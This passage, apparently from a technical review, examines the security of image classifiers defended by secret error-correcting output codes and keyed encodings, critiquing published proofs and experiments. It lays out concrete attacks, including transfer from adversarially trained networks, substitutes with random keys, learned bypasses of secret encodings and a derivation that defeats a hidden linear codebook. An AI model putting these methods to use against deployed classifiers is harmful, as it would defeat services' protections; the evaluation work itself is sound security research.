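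The security assumption is that no change within the budget has a very low failure rate δ. Formally, for every positive power $c$, δ is at least $1/N^c$ once the number of classes is large enough. An experiment with ten classes cannot confirm or refute this, because the assumption is about ever larger numbers of classes. But the reduction also works with a fixed value of δ, which an evaluator can estimate.

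The reduction has five steps:

1. Suppose that some attack fools the ensemble with probability $P$ after $Q$ queries.
2. Given one random network that nobody can query, the attacker draws $M-1$ further columns and trains a network on each.
3. The attacker runs the attack on these $M-1$ networks and answers its queries with them. A lemma is meant to guarantee that the missing network would almost never have altered an answer.
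4. The attack then produces the same change $\rho$ as it would have against the full ensemble, so $\rho$ fools the full ensemble with probability $P$.
5. To fool the ensemble, $\rho$ must flip nearly every network whose column separates $y$ from $t$. A high $P$ therefore implies a low δ, which contradicts the assumption.

The last step yields a number. In about half the columns, $y$ and $t$ have the same sign, and the proof concedes all of these to the attacker. In the other half, the output matches the target's codeword only if $\rho$ flips it. Each column therefore disagrees with the target with probability at least δ/2, while the decoder tolerates disagreement in fewer than a share $r$ of the columns. When δ/2 is greater than $r$, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives

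$$P \le \exp\!\big(-2M(\delta/2-r)^2\big).$$

Hoeffding's inequality requires the columns to fail independently. They do here, although output bits usually fail together, because the image and the change are fixed and the defender tosses coins separately for each column. An image that is easy to attack in every column has a low δ. The bound therefore applies to one image at a time, and an average over many images can hide the vulnerable ones.

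This formula covers a single target class. The proof sums the probabilities for all $N-1$ wrong classes, but the final bound omits the factor of $N-1$. The table includes it, with $N = 10$, $M = 200$ and $r = 0.05$. The last column gives the exact binomial probability instead of Hoeffding's bound.

| Failure rate δ | Bound, one target | Bound, nine targets | Exact value, one target |
|---|---|---|---|
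| 0.40 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.0000000002 |
| 0.30 | 0.018 | 0.16 | 0.000002 |
| 0.20 | 0.37 | No limit | 0.0035 |
| 0.12 | 0.96 | No limit | 0.23 |

The bound is cautious, but the attacker's exact chance of success also rises steeply as δ falls. At δ = 0.4, the output differs from the target's codeword in at least 40 places on average, but the attacker succeeds only if it differs in nine or fewer. At δ = 0.12, the average can be as low as 12, and the attacker may succeed almost a quarter of the time.

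A stricter threshold makes attacks harder but causes more refusals. If each network gets an unchanged image wrong 4 per cent of the time, the ensemble has a 28 per cent chance of refusing it at $r = 0.05$. Doubling $r$ almost eliminates these refusals, but at δ = 0.4 it raises the bound for nine targets from 0.0011 to 0.16.

### Measuring the failure rate

Shi and colleagues estimated δ by training 30 binary networks on random columns. They computed adversarial examples on an ordinary ten-class network, aiming at each wrong class in turn, and counted how often these examples flipped the binary networks' outputs.

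The MNIST experiment used FGSM with a budget of 0.3. The most successful combination, turning a 1 into a 7, flipped the relevant networks' outputs 14 per cent of the time on average. This corresponds to a δ of 0.86, which would make the ensemble extremely hard to fool.

The paper's CIFAR-10 experiments used PGD with a budget of 8 brightness levels. The paper judges that the assumption held for most pairs of classes, but attacks aimed at "frog" often succeeded when the image showed another animal. It concedes that the assumption fails for turning cats, deer and dogs into frogs, and explains that people also find these classes similar. That may explain why the networks share a weakness, but it doesn't help the defender, because a picture of a dog changed by at most eight brightness levels still looks like a dog.

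An attacker who will accept any wrong answer can choose the weakest target. The ensemble's security on an image of a dog therefore depends on the figure for frogs, however strong it is against the other eight targets. An attacker who wants to be classified as one particular person has less choice, so the figure for the attacker and that person matters more.

The measurements are probably too favourable to the defender. The assumption covers every change within the budget, but the experiment tested only one change for each image and target, and that change was computed on a network with a different task. An attacker who knows the method would train binary networks on random columns and search for a change that flips as many of their outputs as possible. This attack can only lower δ, and nobody appears to have measured by how much.

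The sample is also small for judging individual images. A random column separates a given pair of classes half the time, so each estimate rests on about 15 networks. A change that fails against 12 per cent of all such networks still has a 15 per cent chance of flipping all 15. A test of this size can detect a large δ but can't reliably distinguish 0.1 from 0.2, and the security of a 200-column code depends on that difference.

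In a separate experiment, Shi and colleagues attacked the whole ensemble through a substitute model, a small network with two fully connected layers. They trained the substitute, sent new images to the ensemble for labelling over several rounds, and then used FGSM on the substitute. Because the attack software couldn't handle refusals, the ensemble answered every query with a class, which gave the attacker slightly more information than the real system would. A low $r$ gave good protection but somewhat reduced ordinary accuracy.

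This is their only evidence about attackers who adapt their queries, and the attack was weak. It used a two-layer network with no convolutional layers, which is a poor substitute for an ensemble of image classifiers, and FGSM, which takes only one step. The measure of success also counts refusals as successes, so an ensemble that refused every input would have scored 100 per cent.

### What the answers to queries reveal

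The lemma in the third step of the reduction is meant to show that the answers to queries carry almost no information about any single column. A column can affect an answer only if the other $M-1$ outputs put the query right at the rejection threshold. Shi and colleagues count the strings that lie at this distance from a codeword and treat all $2^{M-1}$ possible output strings as equally likely. For ten classes, 200 columns and $r = 0.05$, their count gives a probability of about $5\times10^{-43}$. (The simpler formula in the lemma covers every threshold below a third and gives 0.00006.)

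The outputs and the codewords both depend on the coin tosses the defender used to choose the signs. Each output is equally likely to be 1 or −1, but the output for a picture of a dog will still be close to the dog's codeword, whatever that codeword is, because the networks learned to produce it. The distance between the two is therefore much smaller than the distance between a codeword and a random string.

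A simple calculation shows the size of the error. It is not in the paper, and nobody appears to have published it, so readers may want to check it. Suppose that each column independently gets a certain picture wrong with probability 0.04. One column decides between an answer and a refusal when exactly nine of the other 199 are wrong:

$$\binom{199}{9}(0.04)^9(0.96)^{190} \approx 0.126.$$

This happens about one time in eight. The proof places the boundary at ten errors instead of nine, which gives a probability of 0.100. Either figure is about 41 orders of magnitude higher than the proof's own count. Raising $r$ to 0.1 lowers the probability for this picture to about 0.0003. An attacker could still prepare a series of increasingly blurred pictures, some of which would probably be near the threshold.

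This gap in the proof does not by itself give an attack. An answer that depends on one column may reveal very little about that column, and combining many such answers to recover the codebook is a separate problem. The bound still holds for an attacker who sends no queries, because a change chosen without seeing any answers can't depend on the coin tosses.

A cruder argument doesn't need the lemma and covers queries even when the attacker adapts them. With ten classes, each query has 11 possible answers, including a refusal. An attacker who sends $q$ queries can receive at most $11^q$ different sequences of answers, and each sequence leads to one change to the image. The attacker's chance of success is therefore at most $11^q$ times the chance without queries.

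For δ = 0.4, the exact binomial values limit an attacker's chance of success to about two in a billion without queries, 0.0003 after five queries and 0.44 after eight. From nine queries on, there is no guarantee. A real attacker would probably need many more than nine, since few answers carry as much useful information as the bound assumes. But black-box attackers commonly send hundreds or thousands of queries, far more than this argument covers.

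Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, prove a more general result of this kind for two-class classifiers. Their attacker has unlimited computing power, knows the training method and the data distribution, and can adapt each query to earlier answers. The attacker doesn't know the training examples or the random choices made in training. The attack succeeds if it causes at least half the errors that an attacker with full knowledge could cause.

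Suppose that any single way of changing images succeeds against at most a share $p$ of the classifiers that training could have produced. To succeed with probability $1-\kappa$, the attacker then needs at least

$$\log_2\frac{1-\kappa}{p}$$

queries with yes-or-no answers. For κ = 0.1 and a $p$ of one in a thousand, this is about ten queries. If one way of changing images works against 90 per cent of all possible classifiers, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the attacker needs even one.

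The formula depends only on how widely the classifiers share their weaknesses, not on the number of possible keys. Głuch and Urbanke obtained a strong guarantee for a nearest-neighbour classifier on an artificial task, where the attacker needs a number of queries proportional to the number of training examples. That classifier decides each region from a few nearby examples, so an attacker who learns about one region learns little about the others. Głuch and Urbanke suggest that neural networks may be far less secure in this respect.

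### Only 511 possible networks

A codebook with ten rows and 200 columns takes 2,000 coin tosses to generate. Many of the resulting tables are equivalent, because reordering the columns or reversing all the signs in a column doesn't affect the answers. That leaves about 590 bits of randomness in the key, which is still too many for a brute-force search.

But the attacker doesn't need to search the codebooks, because they are all built from the same small set of networks. Kumoi and colleagues give the number of ways to split $N$ classes into two groups as $2^{N-1}-1$. For five classes this is 15, and *Integer Programming-based Error-Correcting Output Code Design for Robust Classification* (2020) lists them all. For ten classes it is 511, and a random codebook with 200 columns contains about 165 of these splits, since some occur more than once.

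An attacker can train a network on each of the 511 splits without knowing which ones the defender used. This takes about two and a half times as much training as the defender's ensemble. The work of breaking a good cipher, by contrast, grows exponentially with the length of its key. The attacker's networks won't exactly match the defender's, because networks trained on the same split from different random starting weights differ somewhat. But this difference protects any classifier with unpublished weights, whatever code it uses.

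For a given true class and target, 256 of the 511 splits put the two classes on opposite sides. The attacker can run PGD against all 256 networks together to look for the change with the lowest δ. No published work appears to have tried this, although it would test the security assumption directly.

The small number of splits also means that the codebook may not need to be secret. Suppose the assumption holds with δ = 0.4, so that any change within the budget leaves at least 40 per cent of the 256 networks unmoved. A defender could then publish a codebook that contains every split. If the networks classified the original image correctly, even an attacker with all the weights could bring the output no closer than about 102 places from the target's codeword. A decoder with $r = 0.05$ accepts at most 25 wrong signs, so it would reject the output.

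If the assumption fails badly, some change flips almost all 256 networks, and the same change will fool most hidden codebooks. Hiding which 200 columns are in use therefore makes the ensemble, at best, about as strong as a public code that uses all 511. Shi and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their definitions, which cover every change within the budget and don't limit the attacker's computing power.

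Whether a public code of this kind would work is an open question. Philippon and Gagné's white-box attacks fooled separately trained networks on most images, but often didn't turn the whole output into another class's codeword. A strict rejection threshold might have caught many of these attacks. But when the networks shared layers, Zhang and colleagues matched every bit of a target's codeword.

The defender also cannot make up for a low δ by adding columns. At δ = 0.12 and $r = 0.05$, an ensemble would need nearly 5,000 columns to keep the exact binomial limit for nine targets below 1 per cent. Every split would then appear about ten times, so almost nothing about the code would remain secret.

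The number of possible splits grows with the number of classes, reaching 524,287 for 20 classes and about $6\times10^{29}$ for 100. The defender can also let each column ignore some classes, as in the "sparse" codes described in *Integer Programming-based Error-Correcting Output Code Design for Robust Classification*, which raises the number of possible tasks for ten classes to 28,501. The attacker can no longer train every network but can still estimate δ from a random sample, whose size needn't grow with the number of splits. A larger pool is therefore useful only if it contains networks with different weaknesses.

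### Robustness from computational hardness

Shi and colleagues call their classifier computationally secure, but its protection comes from the attacker's lack of information about the codebook, and their assumption sets no limit on the attacker's computing time. A cipher with a short key, by contrast, is secure only because trying every key would take too long. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) proves that a classifier containing no secret can also be robust because of limits on computing power. Adversarial examples for it exist, but finding them would require breaking a cryptographic scheme.

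The construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Producing a valid signature for a new message without the private key is computationally infeasible.

Garg and colleagues start with any classifier, including one that is easy to fool, and change its inputs so that each consists of the original data $x$, a short signature of $x$, and an error-correcting encoding of the public key that checks the signature. Each input has its own new key pair. The new classifier decodes the public key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, it passes $x$ to the old classifier. Otherwise, it refuses to answer.

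The attacker has three options, and none of them works within the budget:

- Changing only the signature leaves $x$ as it was, so the old classifier gives the same answer.
- Changing $x$ requires a valid signature for the new data, which the attacker can't forge in a reasonable time.
- Replacing the public key with one whose private key the attacker knows would allow a new signature. But the error-correcting code spreads the public key over so many bits that replacing it exceeds the budget.

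An attacker with unlimited time can alter $x$ slightly and try every possible signature until one is valid. The signature is short, so the total change remains small and the new classifier is about as vulnerable to this attacker as the old one. An attacker with realistic computing power does hardly better than waiting for the old classifier's ordinary mistakes. This guarantee assumes that sufficiently hard cryptographic problems exist.

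Both designs use error-correcting codes, but the guarantee that a code corrects a certain number of wrong bits is much more useful in Garg and colleagues' design. They apply the code to part of the input, where the attacker's budget directly limits how many bits can change. Shi and colleagues apply it to the classifier's outputs, where one small change to the image can flip many bits at once.

Another version never refuses an input. It assigns an input to class 1 if the input carries a valid signature and to class 0 otherwise. The input contains many copies of the signature, and one valid copy is enough for class 1. An attacker would have to forge a signature to change the class from 0 to 1. Changing it from 1 to 0 would mean spoiling every copy, which takes more changes than the attacker is allowed to make. This version works only for an artificial task, whereas the version with refusals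 can be added to any classifier.

Ordinary photographs carry no signatures, and adding them wouldn't solve the problem. In the proof, changes to the attached public key count toward the attacker's Hamming-distance budget, but someone uploading a picture to a real service can replace the key without changing how the picture looks. The service could accept only signatures from trusted cameras, but an attacker could still put a misleading sticker on an object before the camera photographs it and signs the image. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational hardness can make a classifier robust on natural tasks such as image recognition.

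They also prove a partial converse. Suppose an attacker with unlimited computing power can fool a classifier noticeably more often than any fast attacker can, and an efficient program can generate the data. Then finding adversarial examples for that classifier yields problems that are hard on average, not only in rare cases. A designer who claims this kind of robustness should therefore be able to name the hard problem that protects the classifier. Garg and colleagues can name signature forgery, but Shi and colleagues name no such problem, and for ten classes their attacker only has to train 511 networks.

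Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, ask when a single attack can fool every defender with limited resources. They measure resources by the size of the circuit that a party can run. For any classification task that a circuit somewhat smaller than $\sqrt{S}$ can learn, they prove that at least one of the following exists:

- an attack of size about $S$ that fools every defender much smaller than $\sqrt{S}$
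- a defence of size about $S$ that withstands every attacker much smaller than $\sqrt{S}$

In the first case, the attacker never sees the defender's model, and the defender may make private random choices, so a hidden codebook would not protect a defender of that size. In the second case, the defender publishes its model and its rule for detecting attacks but keeps private the one coin toss that decides which of two checks it applies.

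The result doesn't show how secure hidden codes are, because it lets the attacker submit any input that the defender can't distinguish from a natural one, not just a slightly changed image. It also doesn't establish whether the attack or the defence exists for a task such as recognising photographs.

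## Attacking without the key

An attacker can get past a hidden codebook without learning it. The attacks in the table all work this way but differ in what else the attacker needs. An evaluator should start at the top of the table, because the first attack needs only public data and the last needs all the defender's weights.

| Attack | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Transfer from an ordinary or adversarially trained network | Public data, or a network someone else has published |
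| Transfer from a substitute trained on the target's answers | Some data and many label queries |
| Transfer from substitutes with the attacker's own keys | The defender's method and time to train networks |
| A learned replacement for the secret part | The weights of everything except the secret part |
| Pushing the coded output directly | All the weights, but not the codebook |

### Transfer from an ordinary network

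A binary classifier for one column, trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, learns to estimate the probability that an image belongs to one of the classes with a 1 in that column. This is the sum of those classes' probabilities:

$$q_j(x)=\sum_k C_{kj}\,p_k(x),$$

where $p_k(x)$ is the probability of class $k$ and $C_{kj}$ is bit $j$ of its codeword. An ordinary network estimates the $p_k$ directly. Suppose an attacker gives a picture the features of class $t$, so that $p_t$ comes close to 1. Every $q_j$ then moves towards bit $j$ of the codeword for $t$. The columns in which the true and target codewords differ all flip, and the others stay as they were, whatever the codebook.

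Suppose a classifier uses the seven-bit codebook for cat, dog, ship and truck, and an attacker alters a picture of a dog. If the altered picture has a probability of 0.9 for truck and 0.1 for dog, the seven outputs are 0, 0.9, 0, 0.9, 0.1, 1 and 0.1, which round to 0101010, the codeword for truck. If the probabilities are 0.4 for dog, 0.35 for truck and 0.25 for cat, the outputs round to 0101111. This string is two bits from three different codewords, so a decoder with a one-bit threshold rejects the input. The threshold therefore catches attacks that stop halfway, but a serious attacker will aim at one class and continue well past the substitute's boundary, as the Carlini-Wagner attack does with a high κ.

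Real networks only approximate these sums, and the approximation is probably worst on images unlike the training data, such as adversarial examples. Shi and colleagues' failure rate δ measures how often the approximation fails, but they estimated it using image changes computed on ordinary networks, and the choice of network used to compute the changes can make a large difference.

Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022, *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*) tested their defence LINAC, which uses a secret key to encode each picture before classifying it, against attacks computed on several source networks. They ran four attacks on each source and counted a CIFAR-10 image as safe only if LINAC classified it correctly under all four. At ε = 8/255, LINAC's accuracy was 81.9 per cent when the source was an ordinary network, 55.0 per cent when it was an adversarially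 trained network, and 39.2 per cent when it was another network trained against changes measured in the $L_2$ norm. Both adversarially trained networks were free to download and unrelated to LINAC.

Goodfellow and colleagues had seen a similar difference between sources, and *Defense That Attacks: How Robust Models Become Better Attackers* (2025) also reports it. A likely reason is that an adversarially trained network ignores fragile cues, so fooling it requires changing features that many networks use. Zhao and colleagues tested their hidden code only against attacks from ordinary sources, so it has passed only the easiest version of this test.

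### Changing the encoding to weaken transfer

Some designers change the output encoding to make transfer harder. In *Multi-way Encoding for Robustness*, Kim, Bargal and colleagues (2019) start from how the cross-entropy loss of a one-hot network changes with its logits. The derivative of the loss with respect to logit $i$ is $p_i - t_i$, where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of class $i$ and $t_i$ is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. This derivative is negative for the true class and positive for every other class, whatever the network's weights, so the gradients of all one-hot networks have the same signs at the output. Kim and colleagues argue that some of this similarity persists back to the pixels.

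One defence uses codewords that are lists of 2,000 real numbers. Each class gets a random vector, and the vectors are then made perpendicular to one another and scaled up. The network learns to minimise the squared distance between its output and the right codeword, and the decoder picks the nearest codeword. The sign of the loss's derivative at each output depends on whether that output is above or below its target, so it varies from network to network.

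On MNIST, Kim and colleagues measured how strongly the signs of the input gradients correlated between separately trained networks with the same architecture. The correlation was 0.35 between two one-hot networks, 0.08 between two coded networks and 0.02 between a one-hot network and a coded one. They then attacked networks of two architectures, A and C, using FGSM with a budget of 0.2. The table gives the target's accuracy in per cent when the substitute network had the other architecture.

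| Target | One-hot substitute | Coded substitute |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot, architecture A | 56.8 | 95.5 |
| Coded, architecture A | 92.5 | 82.9 |
| One-hot, architecture C | 30.1 | 83.6 |
| Coded, architecture C | 94.3 | 87.5 |

Adversarial examples transferred best when both networks used the same kind of encoding. Even then, the coded targets kept much more accuracy than the one-hot targets, but one-step attacks are bad at finding their weaknesses. FGSM left the coded targets with 54.9 and 70.5 per cent accuracy even when it used the target's own weights.

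Part of the difference may also come from the attacker's choice of loss. Let $s$ be the network's output and $c_y$ and $c_t$ the codewords of the true and target classes. An attacker can increase the margin $\|s-c_y\|^2-\|s-c_t\|^2$ instead of the training loss. The margin's gradient with respect to $s$ is $2(c_t-c_y)$ for every network with that codebook, so its signs don't vary between networks. Any remaining difference between the networks must come from their earlier layers.

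Kim and colleagues used a margin loss of this type in stronger tests on CIFAR-10, where they added adversarial training and ran PGD for 1,000 steps. With a one-hot substitute, the coded network kept 65.2 per cent accuracy and Mądry and colleagues' one-hot network kept 62.5. With a substitute that used the coded network's own codebook, the figures were 72.2 and 73.8 respectively. The coded substitute was probably a poor source of adversarial examples, since this second attack did slightly less damage to the one-hot network than to the coded one. Kim and colleagues instead take the attack's weakness as evidence that the coded network resists even attackers who know its encoding.

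The code therefore added less than three percentage points against the stronger of the two transfer attacks. It helped more against attackers with all the weights, keeping 52.4 per cent accuracy compared with 44.9, but secrecy can't explain that gain. Kim and colleagues' black-box attacker always knows the encoding. Their comparisons don't include an attacker who doesn't know the code and so trains a substitute with a different random codebook.

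### Black-box tests of output codes

*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) compared nine defences, including error-correcting output codes, on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. It tested them against two kinds of attacker. A "pure" black-box attacker trains a substitute model on the original images and labels. An "adaptive" one trains the substitute on the same images but uses the defended classifier's output labels, including incorrect ones. Both then run six gradient attacks on the substitute.

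Seven of the nine defences improved security by less than 25 per cent compared with an undefended network. This count covers the whole group and doesn't measure output codes separately. The test design is still right for a hidden code, because neither attacker uses a codebook, so publishing or hiding it would not change the result.

Mahmood and colleagues also varied how much of the training data the adaptive attacker had, from 1 to 100 per cent. An evaluator of a hidden code should do the same, since relabelling all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes 50,000 queries, which a real service might block. If the classifier can refuse to answer, the adaptive attacker can record refusals as an extra class. The substitute then learns roughly where the rejection threshold lies, and the attacker can avoid it.

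### Substitutes with the attacker's own keys

An attacker who trains networks with random codebooks can look for one change that fools them all. With codewords of 1s and −1s, a reasonable loss combines an average over keys with Zhang and colleagues' attack, which works on whichever bit agrees least with the target's codeword. For target class $t$, the attacker looks for the change δ within the budget that maximises

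$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min\Big(\min_j C^{(i)}_{tj}\,z^{(i)}_j(x+\delta),\;c\Big).$$

Here $C^{(i)}$ is the codebook of substitute $i$ and $z^{(i)}$ is its raw output. The cap $c$ stops the search from using the whole budget on networks the image already fools. The attacker should test the finished image on networks left out of the average.

Rusu and colleagues attacked LINAC using substitute networks with their own keys, and the attack did surprisingly badly. They first ran the defended classifier with 100,000 wrong keys, testing each on 100 images. Average accuracy was about 30 per cent, and the best key reached 57. With so few images per key, chance alone would put the best of 100,000 about 20 points above the average. They then trained ten networks from scratch with the ten best keys. Adversarial changes computed on all ten left the defended classifier with 75.6 per cent accuracy, compared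 with 39.2 for changes computed on the single best adversarially trained network.

This doesn't show that sampling keys is a weak attack in general. PGD on the ten substitutes left accuracy at 87.3 per cent, while the gradient-free Square attack left it at 75.9, which is a sign of gradient masking. The likely cause is LINAC's encoding, which is hard to differentiate and is part of every substitute. Substitutes for a hidden output code don't have this problem, because an ordinary network maps the pixels to the outputs.

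Rusu and colleagues also seem to have attacked each of the ten substitute networks separately, counting an image as broken if any of the ten changes worked. A single change optimised against all ten might have transferred better, and would suit a real attacker, who may get only one attempt.

### Guessing at secret rounding bits

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent defence and an attacker who explicitly allows for every possible key. The defence is a detector that compares the features an ordinary network computes from an image with a version of the image in which every colour value becomes a prime number. To make this version, the detector scales each value to a whole number and rounds it to the prime below or above, depending on a secret bit for that position. For example, 0.38 is scaled to 38 and rounded to the prime 37 or 41, which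 gives 0.37 or 0.41.

For each description, the detector finds the image's nearest neighbours among reference images and its position relative to a fixed set of cluster centres. It summarises the mismatch between the two descriptions in six numbers, and a small classifier uses them to decide whether the image is adversarial. The idea is that an adversarial change moves the network's features a long way but barely affects the rounded image.

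Kaul and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker that knows the architecture but not the secret bits. The attacker uses a prior, a probability distribution over the possible bits, to look for a change that fools the classifier while keeping the two descriptions consistent under that prior. They report detection of 84 to 90 per cent against two versions of this attack on three datasets. Against standard attacks such as PGD and Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10, accuracy in telling clean images from adversarial ones was 97 to 98 per cent. The adaptive attacker made some progress without the key, but most attempts still failed.

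The secret bits may have little to do with those failures. Kaul and colleagues give figures for a scale of 0 to 10,000, where neighbouring primes are at most 36 apart. A secret bit therefore moves a colour value by at most 0.0036, which is less than one of the 256 brightness levels. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 such bits and so $2^{3072}$ possible keys, but they all produce nearly the same picture, and an attacker who guesses every bit at random is never more than one brightness level out.

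This arithmetic isn't in the paper, and small shifts could still affect which reference images are nearest. An evaluator could settle this by repeating the attack with the true bits and measuring how far detection falls.

### Replacing the secret part with a learned one

Rusu and colleagues give their attacker more information than most black-box tests do. The attacker knows the classifier's weights, architecture and training data, and lacks only the 64-bit key for the encoding placed before the classifier.

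LINAC encodes each picture by fitting a small network to it, called an implicit neural representation, which takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. The fitted network stores an approximate copy of the picture. The key determines the network's random starting weights and the order in which fitting visits the pixels, and both are the same for every picture. LINAC stops fitting after 320 steps, before the copy is accurate. It then records the 256 activations of a middle layer at every pixel and passes this array to the classifier in place of the picture.

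Using a smooth approximation for the gradients alone doesn't work here, because the attacker would still have to run the real encoding to get answers, and that requires the key. Rusu and colleagues' alternative, the Parametric Bypass Approximation, never runs it:

1. The attacker freezes the weights $\hat\theta$ of the defended classifier $f$.
2. In place of the secret encoding, the attacker puts a small trainable function $h_\psi$, which takes an ordinary picture and produces an array of the shape that the classifier expects.
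3. The attacker trains only $h_\psi$ on public labelled images, so that the frozen classifier gives the right answers:
$$\psi^*=\arg\min_\psi\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[L_{CE}\big(f_{\hat\theta}(h_\psi(x)),\,y\big)\big].$$
4. The attacker runs PGD or another attack on the complete bypass, $f_{\hat\theta}(h_{\psi^*}(x))$, which is differentiable throughout.
5. The attacker sends the resulting images to the real classifier.

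The method works because the classifier's weights contain information about the key. The weights are fitted to inputs encoded with that key, so training $h_\psi$ to make the classifier's predictions correct pushes $h_\psi$ towards the same encoding.

Rusu and colleagues designed the bypass to attack LINAC, but it worked far better against an earlier defence by AprilPyone and Kiya. That defence divides an image into 4×4-pixel blocks and rearranges the pixels in every block in the same secret order. A single linear layer can reproduce any of the about $2\times10^{13}$ possible orders exactly, because rearranging pixels is a linear operation. The table gives the accuracy of both defences on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with budgets of 8/255 for $L_\infty$ and 0.5 for $L_2$.

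| Attack | Shuffling, $L_\infty$ | Shuffling, $L_2$ | LINAC, $L_\infty$ | LINAC, $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0 | 97.0 | 93.1 | 93.1 |
| Transfer from an ordinary network | 60.7 | 90.4 | 81.9 | 86.1 |
| Best adversarially trained source | 21.2 | 69.0 | 39.2 | 71.9 |
| Learned bypass | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.3 | 61.2 |

An evaluator who used only transfer attacks would have measured 69 per cent accuracy for pixel shuffling under $L_2$ attacks, when its true accuracy was zero. Taran and colleagues' keyed block also rearranges pixels, so a linear bypass is an obvious test for it too. However, the bypass needs the classifier's weights, which their threat model hides.

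### Why LINAC resisted better

For LINAC, Rusu and colleagues used a bypass with a single convolutional layer, which computes the same weighted sums of neighbouring pixels everywhere in the picture. With this layer in front, the frozen classifier got 95.4 per cent of unchanged test images right, more than with the real encoding. PGD reduced the bypass's accuracy to zero, but PGD attacks computed on the bypass reduced the real classifier's accuracy only to 44 per cent. The 35.3 per cent in the table counts only the images that the real classifier got right under all four attacks.

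The bypass had learned a different way to produce the right labels. Training rewards $h_\psi$ only for labelling ordinary images correctly, and many functions can do that without behaving like LINAC on altered images. A single layer of weighted sums can't copy an encoding in which each value depends on the whole picture through hundreds of fitting steps. Rusu and colleagues plotted the decision boundaries around five test images and found that the bypass's boundaries were smoother than LINAC's, sometimes nearer to the image and sometimes further away. A larger bypass might copy the encoding better, or it might only learn more ways to label ordinary images correctly without copying it.

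LINAC's 35.3 per cent is also an upper limit. The transfer attacks together left 37.0 per cent, but Rusu and colleagues counted them separately from the bypass attacks, and some images probably survived one group but not the other. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 46 per cent at about the same budget with nothing secret. Rusu and colleagues claim only that LINAC hinders attacks and say explicitly that they don't claim it is robust.

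### Stand-ins for a longer fitting process

*Adversarial Robustness of Implicit Neural Representation-Based Classifiers* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, ICML 2026) attacks a related kind of system with more elaborate replacements. Its targets also fit a small network to each picture, but they classify the network's weights and biases, whereas LINAC passes on activations that are still laid out like a picture. Fitting takes about 5,000 steps, which makes direct differentiation impractical. The starting weights are analogous to the key, although the targets are ordinary classifiers, not secret-key defences.

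Kim, Lee and colleagues trained three stand-ins for the fitting process. One is a network that generates the small network's weights from the picture. Another learns to copy the weights that real fitting produces. The third also learns how those weights respond to small changes in the picture. To train it, they nudge the fitted weights by $\Delta\theta$, draw the picture again to get the resulting change $\Delta x$, and train the stand-in so that

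$$\frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial x}\,\Delta x\approx\Delta\theta.$$

This addresses the weakness of Rusu and colleagues' bypass, which learned only from unaltered images. The attacks became stronger as Kim, Lee and colleagues gave this condition more weight.

They measured accuracy in two ways. In the first, the stand-in also processed the altered image, and the strongest attack brought most classifiers' accuracy close to zero. In the second, they used the real starting weights to fit a small network to the altered image before classifying it. The table gives the range across five classifiers, in per cent.

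| Dataset | No attack, real fitting | Attack, measured on the stand-in | Attack, real fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 88.5–99.0 | 0.0–0.2 | 21.6–73.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 70.7–84.5 | 0.1–15.2 | 58.9–75.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.6–57.8 | 0.2–0.5 | 32.7–50.5 |

Kim, Lee and colleagues call the first setting realistic because the attacker doesn't know the starting weights, and they use its results to conclude that these classifiers are not robust. But a service that receives an altered image will process it with its own starting weights, so the last column is closer to what an attacker would achieve. There, the attack lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by between 1.6 and 13.2 percentage points. The near-zero figures show that the learned stand-ins are easy to fool, as the bypass for LINAC was. An evaluator should use a learned stand-in to find adversarial examples, then count how many of them fool the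 real system.

### When only the output layer is secret

Keyed pixel shuffling and LINAC apply their secret to the input before it reaches the classifier. The same kind of replacement also works against a hidden codebook, where the secret is in the output encoding. The next two derivations do not come from published papers, so readers should check them before relying on them.

Suppose the attacker knows every layer of the network except the last, which produces the coded output. Zhao and colleagues assume such an attacker. The situation also arises when a defender downloads a public network, freezes it and trains only a new output layer. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the features that the last known layer computes. The attacker proceeds as follows:

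1. Run public labelled images through the known layers and record their features.
2. Train an ordinary one-hot output layer on those features. With 512 features and ten classes, this layer has only 5,130 weights.
3. Run PGD or the Carlini-Wagner attack on the known layers and the new output layer together, aiming at one class with a wide margin.
4. Send the altered image to the real classifier.

In one case the codebook provides no protection at all. Let each row of the matrix $\Phi$ hold the features of one training image, with a constant 1 added, and let $Y$ hold the one-hot labels. The coded layer then has the targets $YC$, where $C$ is the secret codebook. If the coded layer is linear and minimises the squared error, its weights are

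$$W=(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^{\top}YC=VC,$$

where $V=(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^{\top}Y$ is the one-hot layer that the attacker gets from the same images. The secret layer is therefore just the attacker's layer followed by the codebook. If $v(x')$ is the output of the one-hot layer for the altered image $x'$, the coded output is $v(x')\,C$. Once $v(x')$ has a 1 for class $t$ and 0 for every other class, the coded output is exactly the codeword for $t$, whichever codebook the defender drew.

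The attacker only needs to get close to this target. If $r_k$ is the remaining error in output $k$ of the one-hot layer, each bit of a codeword of 0s and 1s is off by at most $\sum_k|r_k|$. When this sum is below one half, every bit rounds to the right value, and even a decoder that requires an exact match accepts the image. The attacker can therefore minimise $\sum_k|r_k|$ directly. Whether a small enough change to the image can bring the sum below one half depends on the known layers, not on the secret codebook.

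If the attacker uses other public images, their layer will differ somewhat from $V$. The relation is only approximate if the coded layer uses a sigmoid and cross-entropy, as it is for the sums of probabilities from separately trained columns. Zhao and colleagues trained with squared loss, so their design comes close to the exact case if its last layer is linear.

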